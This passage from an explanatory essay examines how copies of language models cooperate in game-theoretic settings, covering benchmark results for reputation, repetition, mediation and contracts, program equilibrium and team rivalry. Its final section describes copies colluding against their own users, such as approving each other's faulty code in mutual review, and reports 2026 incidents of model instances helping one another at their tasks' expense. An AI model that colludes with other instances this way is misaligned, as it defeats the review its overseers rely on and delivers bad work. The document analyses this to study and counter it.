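In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

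| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | All four games | All four games, after selection among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with partners' partners** | 0.36 | 0.23 | Not measured |
| **Reputation, partner's moves only** | 0.41 | 0.32 | Not measured |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

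Reputation did worst, and the extra information made it worse, although in theory it should have helped. With reputation, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when the expected number of rounds was lower, the opposite of what the incentives imply. These models seem to have had trouble using a stranger's history, and newer ones might do better.

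Mediation fell behind contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. The last column shows the results when Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who switch to whichever model earns more. The weaker models mostly disappeared and cooperation became almost complete. A uniform fleet can't improve this way, because there is no better model to switch to.

The averages describe a mixed population, so they don't predict how any one model would do against its own copies. All four mechanisms can support cooperation between identical players, but none guarantees it. If the copies share a policy of always defecting and rejecting every contract, none of them gains by deviating alone.

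Contracts can also divide the gains unequally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude earned less on average than if everyone had defected. Someone who owned both copies wouldn't mind the unequal split, but separate users would. Contracts and mediators also need someone to enforce them, whereas repeated play only requires the players to remember past rounds.

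### Programs that read each other

Copies can have an advantage when players can inspect each other's code. Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, interviews Oesterheld about games in which people submit programs to play for them. Each program can read the other's source code before it moves. Researchers have proposed this setting several times since the 1980s, and the early papers all found the same simple program:

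1. If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, defect.

If both people submit this program, each earns 1 in the running example. Anyone who submits a different program faces a defector and earns at most 0, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, called a program equilibrium in this setting. Like policies that respond to a similarity score, these programs can sustain cooperation even between people who follow causal decision theory (CDT).

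This program defects over any difference in the text, even an extra space or the same rule written in another order ("if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate"). People who write their programs independently are unlikely to produce the same text. With a looser test, a program can pass and still defect. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament in which programs searched each other for particular words, and thinks that the winner contained the right words but defected anyway. Later researchers have therefore designed programs that simulate the opponent or try to prove what it will do.

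Two copies of a language model have nearly identical code, but comparing their weights can't guarantee that both will cooperate, because one copy's prompt might tell it to defect whenever the weights match. The comparison would have to include prompts, which users may want to keep private, and any legitimate difference between two users' instructions would make it fail. Checking only the part of each agent that decides whether to cooperate would be more practical, if developers could separate that part from the rest. This is hard in a language model because the same weights and prompt determine everything the agent does.

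### Rivalry between groups

Among people, competition between groups can encourage cooperation within them. Tonini and Galke tested for this effect in six copies of one small model, which played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In one condition, every copy played every other and tried to get the highest personal score. In another, the copies formed two teams of three, played only the other team and tried to get the highest team score. In the third, they played both teammates and rivals, and pursued both goals. The table shows how often they cooperated.

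| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 14B** | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| **Phi-4 reasoning** | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| **Cogito 14B** | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen and Phi cooperated most in the third condition, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. Cogito didn't follow this pattern, and its answers to the researchers' questions showed the weakest understanding of the game.

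The increase may come from the shared team score rather than from rivalry. The prompt in the third condition told players to care about their team's score, which gives them a shared interest with teammates even without a rival team. Separating the two explanations would require testing a team with a common score and no rival team. Players also cooperated more in the first round of a match, when they didn't yet know whether their opponent was a teammate. But two of each player's five opponents were teammates, so a player who cared about the team had some reason to cooperate at first.

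Rivalry is also poorly suited to getting all the copies to cooperate, since it gives half of them a reason to defect against the other half.

Both teams had the same instructions, so this effect doesn't require different policies. The same is true of most of the other mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Must policies differ? | What a shared policy would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Sorting through partner choice** | Yes | It can't help |
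| **The threat of losing a partner** | No | Leave defectors, and cooperate to avoid being left |
| **Repetition or reputation** | No | Respond to what a partner has done |
| **Mediation or contracts** | No | Propose fair terms and accept them |
| **Reading each other's code** | No, and the simplest version needs identical programs | Cooperate with matching code |
| **Rivalry between groups** | No | Value the team's score |

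### When copies cooperate too well

Cooperation among copies can harm others. Suppose each act of cooperation also harms an outsider by d. The copies still gain b − c, but the total payoff falls if d is greater than b − c, which in the running example means any harm above 1. Sellers who cooperate to keep prices high are one example, and repetition or a contract would help them as much as it would help copies doing something useful. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their results could encourage this kind of collusion.

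The outsider can also be the copies' own user. In incidents in 2026, instances of OpenAI models helped one another to the detriment of their own tasks. Suppose a company has two copies take turns writing and reviewing code, and scores each on how much of its code passes. If each approves the other's faulty work, both score well and the company gets bad code. The copies are cooperating with each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the company would prefer them to defect.

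In *CoopEval*, models cooperated much less when their partners changed every round, even when they could see each other's records, and hardly at all when they met once with no mechanism to support cooperation. A company in this position should therefore be able to make such favours less common by rotating the reviewers and hiding who wrote the code. If the copies used a public mediator or a written contract, the company could at least inspect it. Rotation may not stop copies that cooperate because they expect each other to reason alike, since they don't need a shared history or any communication.
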